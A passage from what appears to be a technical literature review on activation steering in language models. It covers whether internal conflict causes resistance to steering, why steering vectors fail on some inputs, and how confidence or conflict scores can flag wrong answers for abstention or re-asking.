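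They also tested whether only the part of a push that lies along v matters. If so, a direction's effect relative to v should equal its cosine with v, multiplied by how much harder one can push along it than along v for the same side effect. The predicted and measured effects had a correlation of 0.91 to 1.00 across 14 directions in each case, but the predicted sizes were less accurate. For the truthfulness direction nearest the best probe, the predicted effect in Gemma was 33% of v's, while the measured effect was 64%.

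Which direction steers best is less certain than the gap between probing and steering. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27–56% more strongly than v, but this advantage disappeared in two models when the probe and the steering used the same texts. The gap was also less clear for "unknown", where the best probe produced 73–100% as much abstention on uncertain errors as v did. A poor choice between these directions therefore cannot explain why steering so rarely corrected errors.

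Sadeghi and Becker also transferred directions from one model to another, using a linear map fitted to the two models' hidden states on neutral text. For "unknown", a transferred probe kept 89–96% of the receiving model's own above-chance AUROC, but a transferred steering direction kept only 30–79% of the gain in abstention. Part of this loss may come from the map, but detecting a concept in a new model is still weak evidence that the same direction can steer that model.

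### Doubt without a rival

Models that reason at length might be more likely to correct themselves, because making them less confident can prompt them to check their work. *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Olmo 3, Qwen 3 and a distilled version of DeepSeek R1, each with 32 billion parameters. The paper studied backtracking, in which a model reconsiders an answer it has just proposed, often starting with a word such as "Wait" or "But".

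A model can backtrack even when no answers are competing. In 84–89% of the responses, the model proposed only one distinct answer, but it did so five to nine times on average. It may be uncertain whether its work is correct without having an alternative answer, and this uncertainty is not internal conflict.

Cheng and colleagues stopped each model after it proposed an answer and had it rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They calculated a confidence direction by subtracting the average activations for low ratings from the average for high ones. Subtracting this direction from the activations at a single token raised the probability of a backtracking word by 36 to 42 percentage points, and adding it lowered the probability by 22 to 34 points.

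When the researchers kept steering after the model proposed an answer partway through its reasoning, adding confidence shortened the rest of the response by an average of 1,323 tokens, and removing confidence lengthened it by 2,511. Overall accuracy changed by between −1.2 and +0.2 percentage points at the steering strengths they selected.

Near-constant accuracy could conceal many corrections offset by new errors. Cheng and colleagues therefore looked at questions where the model proposed a wrong answer but had found the right one elsewhere in its responses, and at questions where the reverse was true. Adding up their results for the three models gives:

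| Steering | Wrong proposals that ended right (of 744) | Right proposals that ended wrong (of 652) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 121 (16.3%) | 58 (8.9%) |
| Less confidence | 136 (18.3%) | 73 (11.2%) |
| More confidence | 97 (13.0%) | 45 (6.9%) |

Steering the models toward less confidence produced 15 additional corrections and 15 additional mistakes. Both changes are small enough to be chance, especially since each proposal contributes four continuations to these totals. Longer deliberation mostly led the models back to the same answer. They ended up keeping 76% of the wrong proposals without steering and 72% with reduced confidence.

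Doubling the steering strength used to reduce Qwen's confidence lowered its accuracy by 41 points and added more than 14,000 tokens to the average response. A shift in the logit gap no longer describes the effect of steering this strong. Slightly increasing confidence from the start of a response, before the model had explored the problem, shortened responses by 8–20%, but Olmo's accuracy on a difficult mathematics competition fell from 80.8% to 75.8%. Waiting 5,000 tokens before steering recovered most of this loss.

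Cheng and colleagues also computed a direction from the difference between final proposals and earlier ones. This direction was almost perpendicular to the confidence direction and controlled backtracking about as well, but it had little effect on the confidence that the models stated. Changing a behaviour by steering along a direction therefore does not show that the direction represents the internal state that normally causes the behaviour. Che and Li raised the same concern about features for known and unknown names.

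### Easy to unsettle, hard to correct

These results contradict the claim that conflict makes a model resist steering, if steering counts as successful whenever it changes the output. Uncertain errors were far easier to change than confident ones, even with random perturbations. The answers that resisted change were mainly those the model gave consistently, whether right or wrong.

Correcting an undecided model is harder than changing its answer, because the steering must move it toward the right answer on each question. There is no reason to expect a direction for "unknown" or for low confidence to do this. Suppose a model is nearly tied between a right and a wrong answer on 100 questions and currently chooses the right one on 50. If steering unrelated to the truth flips 20 answers at random, about ten will become right and ten will become wrong. Accuracy will stay at about 50%, but counting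 only the corrected errors would make the steering look useful.

Zur and colleagues could steer toward the right answer because they built the steering vector from responses that reached it. Someone who already knows the answer can therefore correct an undecided model, but a system that has to detect and fix its own errors lacks that information. Steering toward abstention is more realistic for such a system, because the target response, "I don't know", is the same for every question.

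Conflict might still cause some resistance to steering, and none of these experiments rules that out. They compare cases that differ in how far the leading answer is ahead, so they cannot separate the effect of conflict from that of a narrow gap. A fairer test would match questions by the gap between the leading answer and the intended one, then compare questions where those two answers have nearly all the probability with questions where many other answers share it. If only the gap matters, the same push should flip both kinds equally often. If the questions with two dominant answers needed a stronger push, that would be evidence that conflict itself makes a model harder to steer.

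## Why one steering direction fails on some inputs

The best argument for resistance to steering assumes that a conflict is spread over many parts of the network. Harshavardhan interprets the small effect of steering between rival features this way, arguing that a push along one rivalry "tilts the competition but does not override the model's full inference process". Suppose a dozen components in different layers contribute to each of two rival answers, Hartford and New Haven. A vector added at layer 10 weakens some of the support for Hartford, but later layers may restore it. If each question also involves different components, no single direction will work for all of them.

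Two results are consistent with this explanation. Pham and colleagues planted conflicts in models and found that the attention heads that resolved them varied from question to question. When Assefa and Cho steered Gemma between contradictory documents, the wording changed in 83 of 960 responses, about three times as often as the choice of source changed. Random directions changed the wording in 39 responses.

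But neither result compares conflicted questions with settled ones that have the same margin. Steering also fails for reasons unrelated to conflict, and researchers have measured those much more thoroughly.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

The usual measure of steerability comes from *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024). The researchers use questions with two options, one of which matches the behaviour under study. If the behaviour is preferring immediate rewards, for example, the matching option might be 10 dollars now and the other 100 dollars in a week. They subtract the other option's logit from the matching option's at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, then fit a straight line to the differences. The slope is the steerability score. If the difference is −1, 0.5 and 2 at strengths −1, 0 and 1, the score is 1.5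 logits per unit of strength. Because the score measures how much the logit difference changes, not whether the answer changes, questions where the model barely prefers one option have no built-in advantage over those where it has a strong preference.

Tan and colleagues tested steering vectors on 40 datasets with Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. Many inputs had a negative slope, meaning the vector made the intended option less likely. These "anti-steerable" inputs made up almost half of several datasets. An average can hide these inputs. If half of the inputs gain 2 logits and the other half lose 1, the average gain is 0.5 logits, and the vector appears to work weakly on every input.

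Part of the variation came from the answer format. On some datasets the vector worked better when the option matching the behaviour was labelled B rather than A, or "Yes" rather than "No", although the training data contained these combinations equally often. On other datasets the format explained very little of the variation. Datasets that were hard to steer in one model also tended to be hard to steer in the other, which is evidence that the difficulty comes more from the behaviour itself than from one model's uncertainty about particular questions. Tan and colleagues suggest that a behaviour with a single name may correspond to several separate behaviours inside the model.

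### Training examples that disagree

In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) looked for the cause in the data used to build the vectors. Braun used Llama-2-7B-Chat and 36 of the same datasets. To build each vector, Braun took the activation after the matching option minus the activation after the other option for each of 250 training questions, then averaged the results.

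Steering had larger average effects and moved fewer inputs the wrong way on datasets whose activation differences pointed in similar directions. Braun measured this agreement as the average cosine similarity between each difference and the steering vector. Across all datasets, 29–43% of test inputs moved the wrong way, depending on how Braun had written the training prompts. The share was 9.5–22.5% for the six most steerable datasets and around half for the six least steerable.

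The lengths of the vectors give an idea of how much the examples disagree. When differences point in different directions, they partly cancel, and their average is shorter than they are. If all the differences have length L and their average is v, then

average cosine with v = ‖v‖ / L

In the most steerable datasets, a typical difference was about twice as long as v, so its average cosine with v was about 0.5. In the least steerable, it was more than four times as long, so the average cosine was below 0.25. The formula is a reasonable approximation here because lengths varied fairly little within a dataset. The average cosine between two training examples is roughly the square of these values, which is 0.25 for the most steerable datasets and less than 0.06 for the least. Even where steering works best, the differences for two questions about the same behaviour point in only modestly similar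 directions.

Braun also projected the training activations onto the steering vector and found that steering was less reliable where the activations for matching and non-matching options overlapped. In one less steerable dataset, other linear classifiers still separated the two groups almost completely. The model therefore distinguishes the options there, but mainly along directions other than the average difference. This fits the gap that Sadeghi and Becker found between probing and steering directions.

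This disagreement between training examples is distinct from conflict inside a single prompt, though the two are easy to confuse. A model can answer ten questions with complete confidence and still yield a poor steering vector, because the activation differences for those questions point in ten directions. If the differences are parallel, they can produce a good vector even when the model is evenly split on every question. In the standard recipe, the researcher writes the answer into the prompt before recording the activations, so the model is no longer choosing between the options at that point.

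It is also unclear whether agreement among the differences makes steering reliable or merely accompanies it. Braun acknowledges that the evidence is correlational, and another experiment in the thesis counts against a simple causal explanation: adding instructions or worked examples to the training prompts made the differences agree more, but the resulting vectors steered no better. One likely reason is that the added text is the same for every question, so it adds a common component to all the differences, whether or not that component controls the behaviour. The comparison is not quite fair, because the test prompts always used the original format. Still, vectors from different kinds of prompt tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets, even though some had a cosine similarity of only 0.07, so better training prompts are unlikely to solve the problem.

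### Concepts the output step cannot use

A direction may also be consistent across examples and still not affect the answer. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, predicts when this will happen from the share of prompts on which the logit lens ranks the right token first at a given layer. Billa tested this predictor on 24 families of prompts with two possible answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia". For each family, Billa computed a difference-of-means vector from one answer to the other, added it to prompts with the first answer, and measured how much the probability of the second rose.

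A concept's highest lens accuracy at any layer predicted the largest rise in probability from steering, with a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. Part of this correlation comes from concepts with a lens accuracy near zero, which hardly moved. Among families with a lens accuracy above 0.1, the correlation was only about 0.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-2.8B, but between 0.84 and 0.93 in the other three models. Lens accuracy in Gemma also predicted steering in Llama-3.1-8B almost as well as Llama's own did, so it probably reflects the concept rather than one model's uncertainty about individual prompts.

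To work out why steering fails, Billa also trained a small non-linear network at each layer to correct the hidden state before applying the unembedding matrix. Comparing the two accuracies gives three regimes:

| Accuracy of the small network | Lens accuracy | Billa's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The model has not yet represented the concept, so no method can steer it |
| High | Low | A difference-of-means vector fails, but other methods might work |
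| High | High | A difference-of-means vector works |

Gemma-2-2B passes through the last two regimes when it handles sequences such as the days of the week. The network's accuracy exceeds 0.9 by layer 5, but lens accuracy stays at zero until layer 18. Steering had no effect at layer 13 but worked at layer 24.

The boundary between the first two regimes is uncertain. On geography questions, the small network reached 100% accuracy, while Gemma answered only 60% correctly. The network must have learned some answers from its own training prompts or found information that Gemma does not use. Billa describes the middle regime as non-linear encoding, but an ordinary linear classifier could tell the answer groups apart with more than 93% accuracy at every layer. The information is present in a linear form, but not the one that the output step uses.

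The projection k from the previous section, which measures how much a steering vector favors the intended answer, explains why steering fails on some inputs. Billa multiplied each vector by the unembedding matrix and ranked the tokens it promotes. The target token ranked first for solid and liquid but below 13,000th for even and odd, where steering barely changed the answer despite a lens accuracy of 0.27.

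Gender may be another exception, but Billa's paper reports conflicting results for it. The main text says steering raised the probability of "she" by only 0.012, while the table of results lists a rise of 0.151 for gender, one of the larger effects on Gemma. Billa attributes the small rise to a starting probability of about 0.4, which left little room for improvement. But a given push should have close to its greatest effect at that probability. If the 0.012 figure is correct and most of the remaining probability was on "he", this would be a near-tie that resists steering, as the resistance claim predicts. If the table is correct, there may be nothing to explain.

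Billa also measured how sensitive each layer is to small random changes:

λ = average of ‖f(h + aε) − f(h)‖ / a, with a = 0.01‖h‖

Here h is the hidden state, f computes the logits from that layer onward, and ε is one of ten random unit vectors. A λ of 500 means a small push moves the logits 500 times as far as it moves the hidden state. Steering tended to work worse at layers with a high λ, where its effects are harder to predict. In the arithmetic family, λ fell from 1,038 at layer 18 to 415 at layer 24 while lens accuracy rose, so depth may explain part of this pattern. λ measures how far the logits move rather than how much the answers conflict, and two answers can be exactly tied at a layer where λ is low.

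Finally, Billa grouped the failures on individual prompts by their measurements. The shares are ranges over three families:

| Type of failure | Share of failures | What characterises it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong direction | 30–90% | The activation has a negative projection onto the steering direction |
| Indistinguishable from success | 10–35% | The measurements match those of successes, and the right token ranks second to fifth |
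| Chaotic | 10–27% | High λ and an activation far from the average |
| Low engagement | About 10% | Very low λ and a low projection |

Billa attributes wrong-direction failures to missing knowledge, but strong support for the opposite answer would also give a negative projection. The failures that look like successes are the closest to internal conflict, because the right answer is not far behind the model's top answer. It is unknown whether the model strongly supported one wrong answer or weakly supported several.

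### Too weak or too strong

Steering is harder to judge when the model writes a full response, because a strong push can introduce the intended concept but make the text incoherent. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, therefore distinguish three outcomes. A response is under-steered if the concept is missing, over-steered if it no longer answers the prompt coherently, and successful if it expresses the concept and still answers the prompt coherently. They combined 150 concepts, from using emojis to writing as a caring peer, with 50 prompts, three small models, two steering methods and many steering strengths. A language model then labelled the resulting 1.42 million responses.

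Steering succeeded in only 10.7–23.2% of responses, depending on the model and method. These figures average over every strength tested, including many that were far too weak or too strong, so they do not mean that about 80% of prompts cannot be steered. Success rates varied more across concepts than across prompts. Surface features such as emojis and capital letters were the hardest to steer, with success rates of 7–15%.

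Fan and colleagues then tried to predict the outcome from the first six tokens. They ran the model with steering, ran it again on the same tokens without steering, and compared the hidden states h̃ (steered) and h (unsteered) at seven layers. Two measurements were the most useful for prediction:

cos(h̃, v) and cos(h̃ − h, v)

where v is the steering vector. The second is exactly 1 at the layer where the researchers add v, and falls toward zero if later layers turn the shift in another direction. Steering outcomes thus depended more on where the shift pointed than on its size. The first two tokens accounted for more than 75% of the predictor's total feature importance.

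The predictor's macro-F1 was about 0.7 on concepts it had not seen in training. For each outcome, F1 combines the share of actual cases the predictor finds with the share of its predictions of that outcome that are right, and macro-F1 is the plain average over the three outcomes. Over-steering was the easiest outcome to recognise, but the predictor mistook 20–37% of successes for under-steering.

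The predictor used the geometry of the shift, its change over time, the length of the vector and the steering strength. It had no measurement of conflict between answers, such as entropy, margin or a count of competing continuations, so the experiment cannot show whether conflict would have improved the predictions. The most useful measurement could still reflect conflict, if components that support a rival answer push the shift away from v, but ordinary non-linear processing would also turn the shift.

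Changing the steering strength also fixed many failures. Fan and colleagues used the predictor to rank strengths for each prompt and concept, then tried up to 20 of them. This method reached about 98% of the success rate of an exhaustive search while generating about 11% as much text.

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* offers one reason the best strength varies. In its simplified model, each token has a value M that measures its association with the target concept. Increasing the steering strength a raises a token's probability only while its M is above the average for the steered distribution. That average rises as a grows, so most tokens' probabilities peak and then fall.

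Suppose three tokens have M values of 0, 1 and 2, and the middle one is the intended output. If their starting probabilities are 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, the middle token's probability peaks at a steering strength of 2.25. If the starting probabilities are 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05, it peaks at 1.10. A strength that suits one prompt can therefore be too weak or too strong for another, even when the direction is right for both.

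### Recovery while the model is writing

In one well-documented case, a model works against steering. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models to explain everyday and technical topics while strengthening an unrelated SAE feature at every token. In one example, they asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain how to calculate probability while strengthening a feature for body positions. The model began with standing, sitting and lying, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and then explained probability. A judge model scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75. The steering was still active during the second attempt, which contained a stray reference to optics.

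Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered responses and improved on its first attempt in 3.8%. The improvement rate was below 1% in the four smaller models. Without steering, none of 7,892 responses contained a restart. The judge counted only explicit restarts, so these figures exclude any responses that drifted back to the topic without comment.

Much of this recovery depends on the text already in the response. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered Llama the beginning of an off-topic response, it tried to correct itself in 7–13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those attempts succeeded. Steering lowered both rates, with attempts in only 2–3% of cases and half of them succeeding.

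However, the text alone does not fully explain why the model stays on topic. The steered model stayed on topic better after a spontaneous correction than after the researchers supplied an on-topic passage of the same length, and its improvement over having neither was 2.1 times as large. The researchers also found 26 SAE features whose activity differed between on-topic and off-topic responses. Setting these features to zero lowered the rate of successful restarts from 3.8% to 2.8%, while zeroing random features did not reduce restarts. So some internal process probably helps the model return to the question.

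McKenzie and colleagues provide good evidence of resistance, but weak evidence that conflict between answers causes it. The steering itself created the clash between the feature and the question, and nobody measured whether the model had been undecided beforehand. Restarts were also most common at moderate strengths, since stronger steering led to repetitive text. And because a restart takes many tokens, restarts can't explain why steering had the opposite of its intended effect on some inputs in Tan and colleagues' experiments, which measured a single answer token.

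### An experiment that could decide

A decisive test would have to match questions by margin, score conflict before steering, and try more than one direction. Billa's two-answer families are a good starting point. In one family, the candidate answers to every question are "Europe" and "Asia", so a direction from one to the other has a clear meaning.

The researcher would first run the model without steering and record the margin between the two answers, the probability left for all other answers, and a conflict score. The score must measure something other than the margin or entropy. It could count how often the lead switches between the two answers from one layer to the next, ignoring very small leads. The researcher would then pair each high-conflict question with a low-conflict question from the same family that has the same leading answer and nearly the same margin. For example, "Europe"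 might lead by one logit on both questions, with the lead changing four times across layers on one and never on the other.

The researcher would then steer the model toward the other answer on both questions, once with a single direction for the whole family and once with one of several directions. The researcher could get the several directions by sorting the training questions into groups with similar activation differences and computing a vector for each group. The researcher would choose which vector to use by applying a rule, fixed in advance, to the unsteered activations. To check whether the grouping matters, the researcher would repeat the test with the training questions sorted at random into the same number of groups. Because the best steering strength varies between prompts, the researcher should measure the smallest strength at which the intended answer becomes more likely than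 the alternative, along with the side effects on unrelated text.

The possible explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | With one direction | With several directions |
|---|---|---|
| Only the margin matters | Both groups need the same strength | Little changes |
| Questions need different directions, regardless of conflict | Both groups fail equally often | Both groups improve equally |
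| Conflict changes which direction a question needs | High-conflict questions need more strength | The difference disappears |
| Conflict itself causes resistance | High-conflict questions need more strength | The difference remains |

The last two rows matter most for the resistance claim. In either case, conflict would be a useful warning that a standard steering vector may fail, but only the last would mean that choosing a better direction cannot fix the problem. If the groups had success rates of 40% and 50% at a fixed steering strength, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level would require nearly 400 questions in each group.

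Matching cannot rule out every hidden difference between the groups, so a second version could create the conflict by training, as Pham and colleagues did. The researcher would give a contradictory second biography to randomly chosen invented people, and use the same two universities throughout so that one direction could apply to everyone. People with a single biography will usually have much larger margins, so the researcher would have to train on them less often until the two groups' margins overlap, which would be the hard part.

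## Flagging unreliable answers

A conflict score could be useful even if steering cannot correct a conflicted model, because a system could withhold the answers that the score flags or send them to a person. Leading models still need such a check. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, reports how often two new OpenAI models guess when they do not know a fact. GPT-6.2 Astra gave a wrong answer instead of declining on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol did so on 55%. At Astra's rate, a model that knows the answers to 600 of 1,000 questions will answer 236 of the other 400 wrongly and decline 164.

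Knowing more facts does not stop a model from guessing. Astra guesses even though only one model, Claude Fable 5.2, answers more of the test's questions correctly. Badly worded questions probably do not explain most of the guessing, because Artificial Analysis (2026) had revised or replaced ambiguous and erroneous ones in October.

### Thresholds and coverage

In selective answering, a system gives an answer only if the answer's score passes a threshold. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers. A stricter threshold lowers coverage and, if the score helps predict correctness, raises the accuracy of the remaining answers.

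AUROC summarises every possible threshold, so it does not directly show what happens at any one of them. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 300 are wrong. Assume that the scores of right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, and that the average for right answers is higher by d. Then

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. If the threshold wrongly flags 10% of the right answers, it catches this share of the errors:

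share caught = Φ(d − 1.28)

Harshavardhan's rivalry score had an AUROC of 0.689, which implies a d of 0.70. Softmax confidence had 0.808, which implies 1.23.

| | No flags | Rivalry score | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 0 | 84 (28%) | 144 (48%) |
| Right answers flagged | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Answers still given | 1,000 | 846 | 786 |
| Accuracy on those answers | 70.0% | 74.5% | 80.2% |

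Even softmax confidence misses more than half of the errors. Catching 90% of them would mean wrongly flagging 52% of the right answers with softmax confidence and 72% with the rivalry score. Both scores would probably do worse on ordinary questions than on the ones Harshavardhan selected.

The best threshold depends on how harmful a mistake is. If a wrong answer does c times as much harm as a right answer does good, and declining does neither, the system should answer only when the probability of being right exceeds c/(1 + c). For c = 3, that is 75%. Patel and colleagues' three-feature classifier allows the same kind of tradeoff at different cutoffs. But the rule works only if the probabilities match actual accuracy, which a high AUROC does not guarantee.

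### When a weaker signal helps

A score that is worse than softmax confidence can still improve on it if the two make different mistakes. Suppose the rivalry score and softmax confidence vary independently among right answers, and also among wrong ones. Under the normal model, the best combination has

d = √(0.70² + 1.23²) ≈ 1.41

This gives an AUROC of 0.84 and catches 55% of the errors, or about 166 instead of 144. If the two scores correlate at 0.3 within each group, the combination catches only 50%. At a correlation of 0.57, the rivalry score adds nothing. Knowing each score's AUROC is not enough to tell which of these cases applies.

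Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, trained a probe on Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states to detect wrong answers that the model repeats every time. It reached an AUROC of 0.825. They then ran the same answers through a smaller model and trained a second probe on that model's hidden states. With Llama-3.2-3B, the second probe reached only 0.813, but combining the two raised the AUROC to 0.845. With Qwen2.5-3B, which is from the same family as the original model, the second probe did as well as the first, but the combination reached only 0.836. These differences are small, but they fit the idea that a second signal helps more when its mistakes differ from those of the first.

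A conflict score should be judged by whether adding it to softmax confidence improves predictions on new questions. Resampling the questions gives an interval for the gain in AUROC. Researchers must also choose the layer without looking at the test questions. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026), a study of how models respond to challenges, found that picking the best layer after seeing the results inflated a probe's score by about 0.02. Many of the gains in this literature are no larger than that. Li and colleagues applied a strict check that required the whole interval for the gain to lie above 0.02, and only one of their four main results passed.

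Activations may also be better for predicting a model's behavior than its correctness. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a hidden-state probe beat the best prompt-based predictor of correctness by at most 3 percentage points. The probe's lead was 7.4 points over a predictor based on the prompt's words when the task was to predict whether a model would refuse or make something up. The paper's explanation is that refusal depends on the model, whereas correctness also depends on the world. A conflict score may have the same limitation and predict hesitation better than error.

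### Confident errors

A conflict score can't flag a wrong answer when the model's activations support only that answer, even if the score measures conflict perfectly.

Tan, Sun and colleagues measured how much harder such errors are to detect. They called an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all meant the same as the model's main answer. The table gives the range of AUROCs for four models on two question sets:

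| Method | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Probe, same question set | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| Probe, other question set | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |
| Probe plus second model, same set | 0.81–0.93 | 0.89–0.98 |

Semantic entropy could not detect these errors, because the researchers selected errors on which the samples agreed. The probes did considerably better, so the activations contain information about these errors that the samples lack. Some of that information may concern the type of question rather than the answer, which would help explain why the probes did worse on another question set.

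In the Qwen and Llama families, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors on science questions, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. A second model helps flag self-consistent errors because models seldom share them. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

Models sometimes make confident errors on questions they can answer correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model had answered correctly in all six attempts. They then placed each question in a new setting, such as a child asking for help with a school project, and kept the cases where the model now answered wrongly. In 10% to 40% of these errors, the model's certainty was above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. This held whether they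 measured certainty by the probability of the first token, the probability margin or semantic entropy.

The percentages cover only errors on questions the model can answer. One of the two settings casts the model as the weaker of two students taking a test, so some wrong answers there could be role-play, but the other setting, the child's request, doesn't have this problem. The two settings often produced confident errors on the same questions, so the errors are not just noise. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, 27% of the questions with a confident error in either setting had one in both, compared with about 4% for randomly chosen errors.

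A conflict score is most promising in these cases, because the model can produce the right answer and its activations may still contain some support for it. Simhi and colleagues measured certainty only from the output, so their results do not show whether the activations contain that support.

In other confident errors, the model seems to hold no right answer alongside the wrong one. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions on 22,267 factual questions. They counted an error as confident if its tokens had a geometric mean probability of at least 0.95. Instruction tuning multiplied the number of confident errors by 10 to 35. Part of this increase reflects a general rise in confidence, since right answers above the cutoff also became 1.7 to 3.6 times as common. But the paper's counts imply that the share of answers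 above the cutoff that were wrong also rose, from 3–4% to 11–26%.

Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase in confident errors after tuning to changes in the models' weights. In their own comparison, the chat format has a larger role than this implies, at least in some models. Llama-3-8B made 18 confident errors before tuning. After tuning, it made 637 in its chat format but only 108 with plain prompts. For Mistral-7B, about half of the increase remained with plain prompts.

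In one study, 68.4% of confident errors recurred unchanged in all ten additional answers sampled for each question. The reported AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 in base models to 0.51 in tuned ones. The 0.51 figure is close to what Tan, Sun and colleagues found for self-consistent errors alone, so it probably underestimates the AUROC for all errors in tuned models.

Huang and colleagues also used the logit lens to look for signs of error inside Mistral-7B. For confident answers, the margin stayed near zero through the first 85% of the layers and then rose above 4 logits within three layers, whether the answer was right or wrong. The right answer was the top token in only 3.8% of the confident errors and ranked below 50th in more than a third of them, so a score that compares the leading tokens would rarely include the right answer. However, the logit lens can miss information that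 a trained probe detects.

Missing context can have the same effect. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026), models that weren't shown a text's definitions answered questions about words the text uses in its own way. Disagreement among ten samples predicted DeepSeek V4 Flash's errors with an AUROC of 0.616, and 0.557 for common words with a new meaning. For example, a contract might define "month" as 28 days, but a model that sees only a later clause has no evidence against the usual meaning.

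### Abstaining and asking again

The simplest response to a flag is to withhold the answer, and models already do something similar themselves. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four answer choices each. Without a way to abstain, it answered 63.7% correctly. When it could abstain, it did so on 56.6% of the questions and answered 69.1% of the rest correctly.

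GPT-4o's confidence in the first round predicted when it would abstain in the second. A rise of 0.1 in confidence lowered the probability of abstaining by about 12 percentage points, and confidence had about ten times the effect of the question's difficulty. The researchers measured confidence before GPT-4o had the option to abstain, so the prospect of abstaining could not have influenced it.

But GPT-4o used this information poorly. Its softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.90. Under the normal model above, answering only the 43.4% of questions with the highest confidence would give an accuracy of about 94%, not 69.1%. The prompt included a false warning that some questions might have no correct option, which may partly explain the gap. Still, an external threshold on softmax confidence would probably work much better than letting the model decide which questions to answer.

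To test whether confidence causes abstention, Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B. They computed a direction by contrasting correct answers that had a large margin over the option to abstain with correct answers that had a small margin. Adding or subtracting this direction moved the abstention rate from 28.2% without steering to as low as 7.0% and as high as 66.5%. This is weaker evidence about confidence than it appears, because the two groups also differed in how close the model was to abstaining, and a direction that simply favors the abstention option could have produced the same result.

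Gemma's hidden states predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59, slightly below the 0.62 of its output confidence. Any further information about correctness in the hidden states did not help predict when the model abstained. A model that abstains without using such information will keep giving wrong answers when its confidence is high.

Instead of withholding a flagged answer, a system can ask the model to reconsider. Lee tested this by telling four models "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" after every answer. With up to 1,024 tokens in which to reply, Qwen3-4B corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones. If a is the accuracy before the challenge, c the correction rate and k the rate of abandoning right answers, accuracy changes by

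Δ = (1 − a)c − ak

The challenge helps if a is below c/(c + k), which is 76% for Qwen3-4B.

By this rule, it is better to challenge only flagged answers. At Qwen3-4B's rates, challenging all 1,000 answers in the example would correct 130 wrong answers and make 95 right ones wrong, a net gain of about 35. Challenging only the 214 flagged by softmax confidence would correct 62 and make 10 wrong, a net gain of about 52. The real advantage would be smaller, because low confidence also predicts which right answers a model will abandon. If it abandoned 30% of the flagged right answers, the net gain would be 41.

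### Steering only when a signal fires

Lee also tried steering as a response to the challenge. The steering vector was the average hidden state when a model kept a right answer minus the average when it abandoned one. In Qwen3-4B, strong steering stopped the model from abandoning right answers, but it also cut corrections of wrong ones from 13.8% to 1.5%, so accuracy did not change. The vector controlled whether the model changed its answer, regardless of whether the change was an improvement.

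A gate could supply that distinction. Lee applied the vector only where a classifier predicted that the first answer was right, and in some versions pushed the other way elsewhere. The table gives the largest gains in accuracy:

| Model | Trained gate | Perfect gate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.4 points | 6.9 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0 points | 1.5 points |

In Harshavardhan's experiment, the gates predicted correctness with an AUROC of about 0.81, similar to softmax confidence. Better error detection could have improved results a lot for Qwen3-4B, but even perfect detection would hardly have helped for Qwen3-8B, because the steering vector itself had little effect. These models had to answer without reasoning first, which suppresses self-correction, so the results may not apply to longer replies.

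Uncertainty can also determine when to steer within a single response. Alvi, Shuvo and colleagues tried this in *Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) with LLaVA-1.5-7B, which often mentions objects that are not in the picture. Their gate adds a steering vector when the hidden state's direction differs too much from the vector's, and a smaller difference is enough when the previous token's entropy was high.

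Without steering, 53% of the captions mentioned at least one absent object. A gate with a fixed threshold lowered this to 32%, and adjusting the threshold for entropy lowered it to 29%. A fixed gate that steered as often as the adjusted one reached 30.5%, so entropy accounts for at most a small part of the improvement, about 1.5 points. The adjustment adds about 2% to the running time, but it cannot help with the first token of an answer, because there is no earlier token to measure.

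*Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (Jung, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) studies answers that change when an image becomes slightly brighter or blurrier. When the probability margin between the top two tokens is small, its method weakens the part of the hidden state associated with such changes and computes the token again.

A margin below 0.3 caught most of the tokens where altering the image changed the prediction, but it also raised many false alarms. It flagged 93.0% of these tokens and 11.7% of the others. Since the others were about 32 times as common, the prediction had changed for only a fifth of the flagged tokens.

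With Qwen3-VL-8B, the method restored 45–67% of the changed answers, but it also changed 6–20% of the answers to unaltered images. A restored answer is the one the model gave originally, which may have been wrong. The method could therefore make a model more consistent, which is Jung and colleagues' stated aim, without making it more accurate.

### Access and cost

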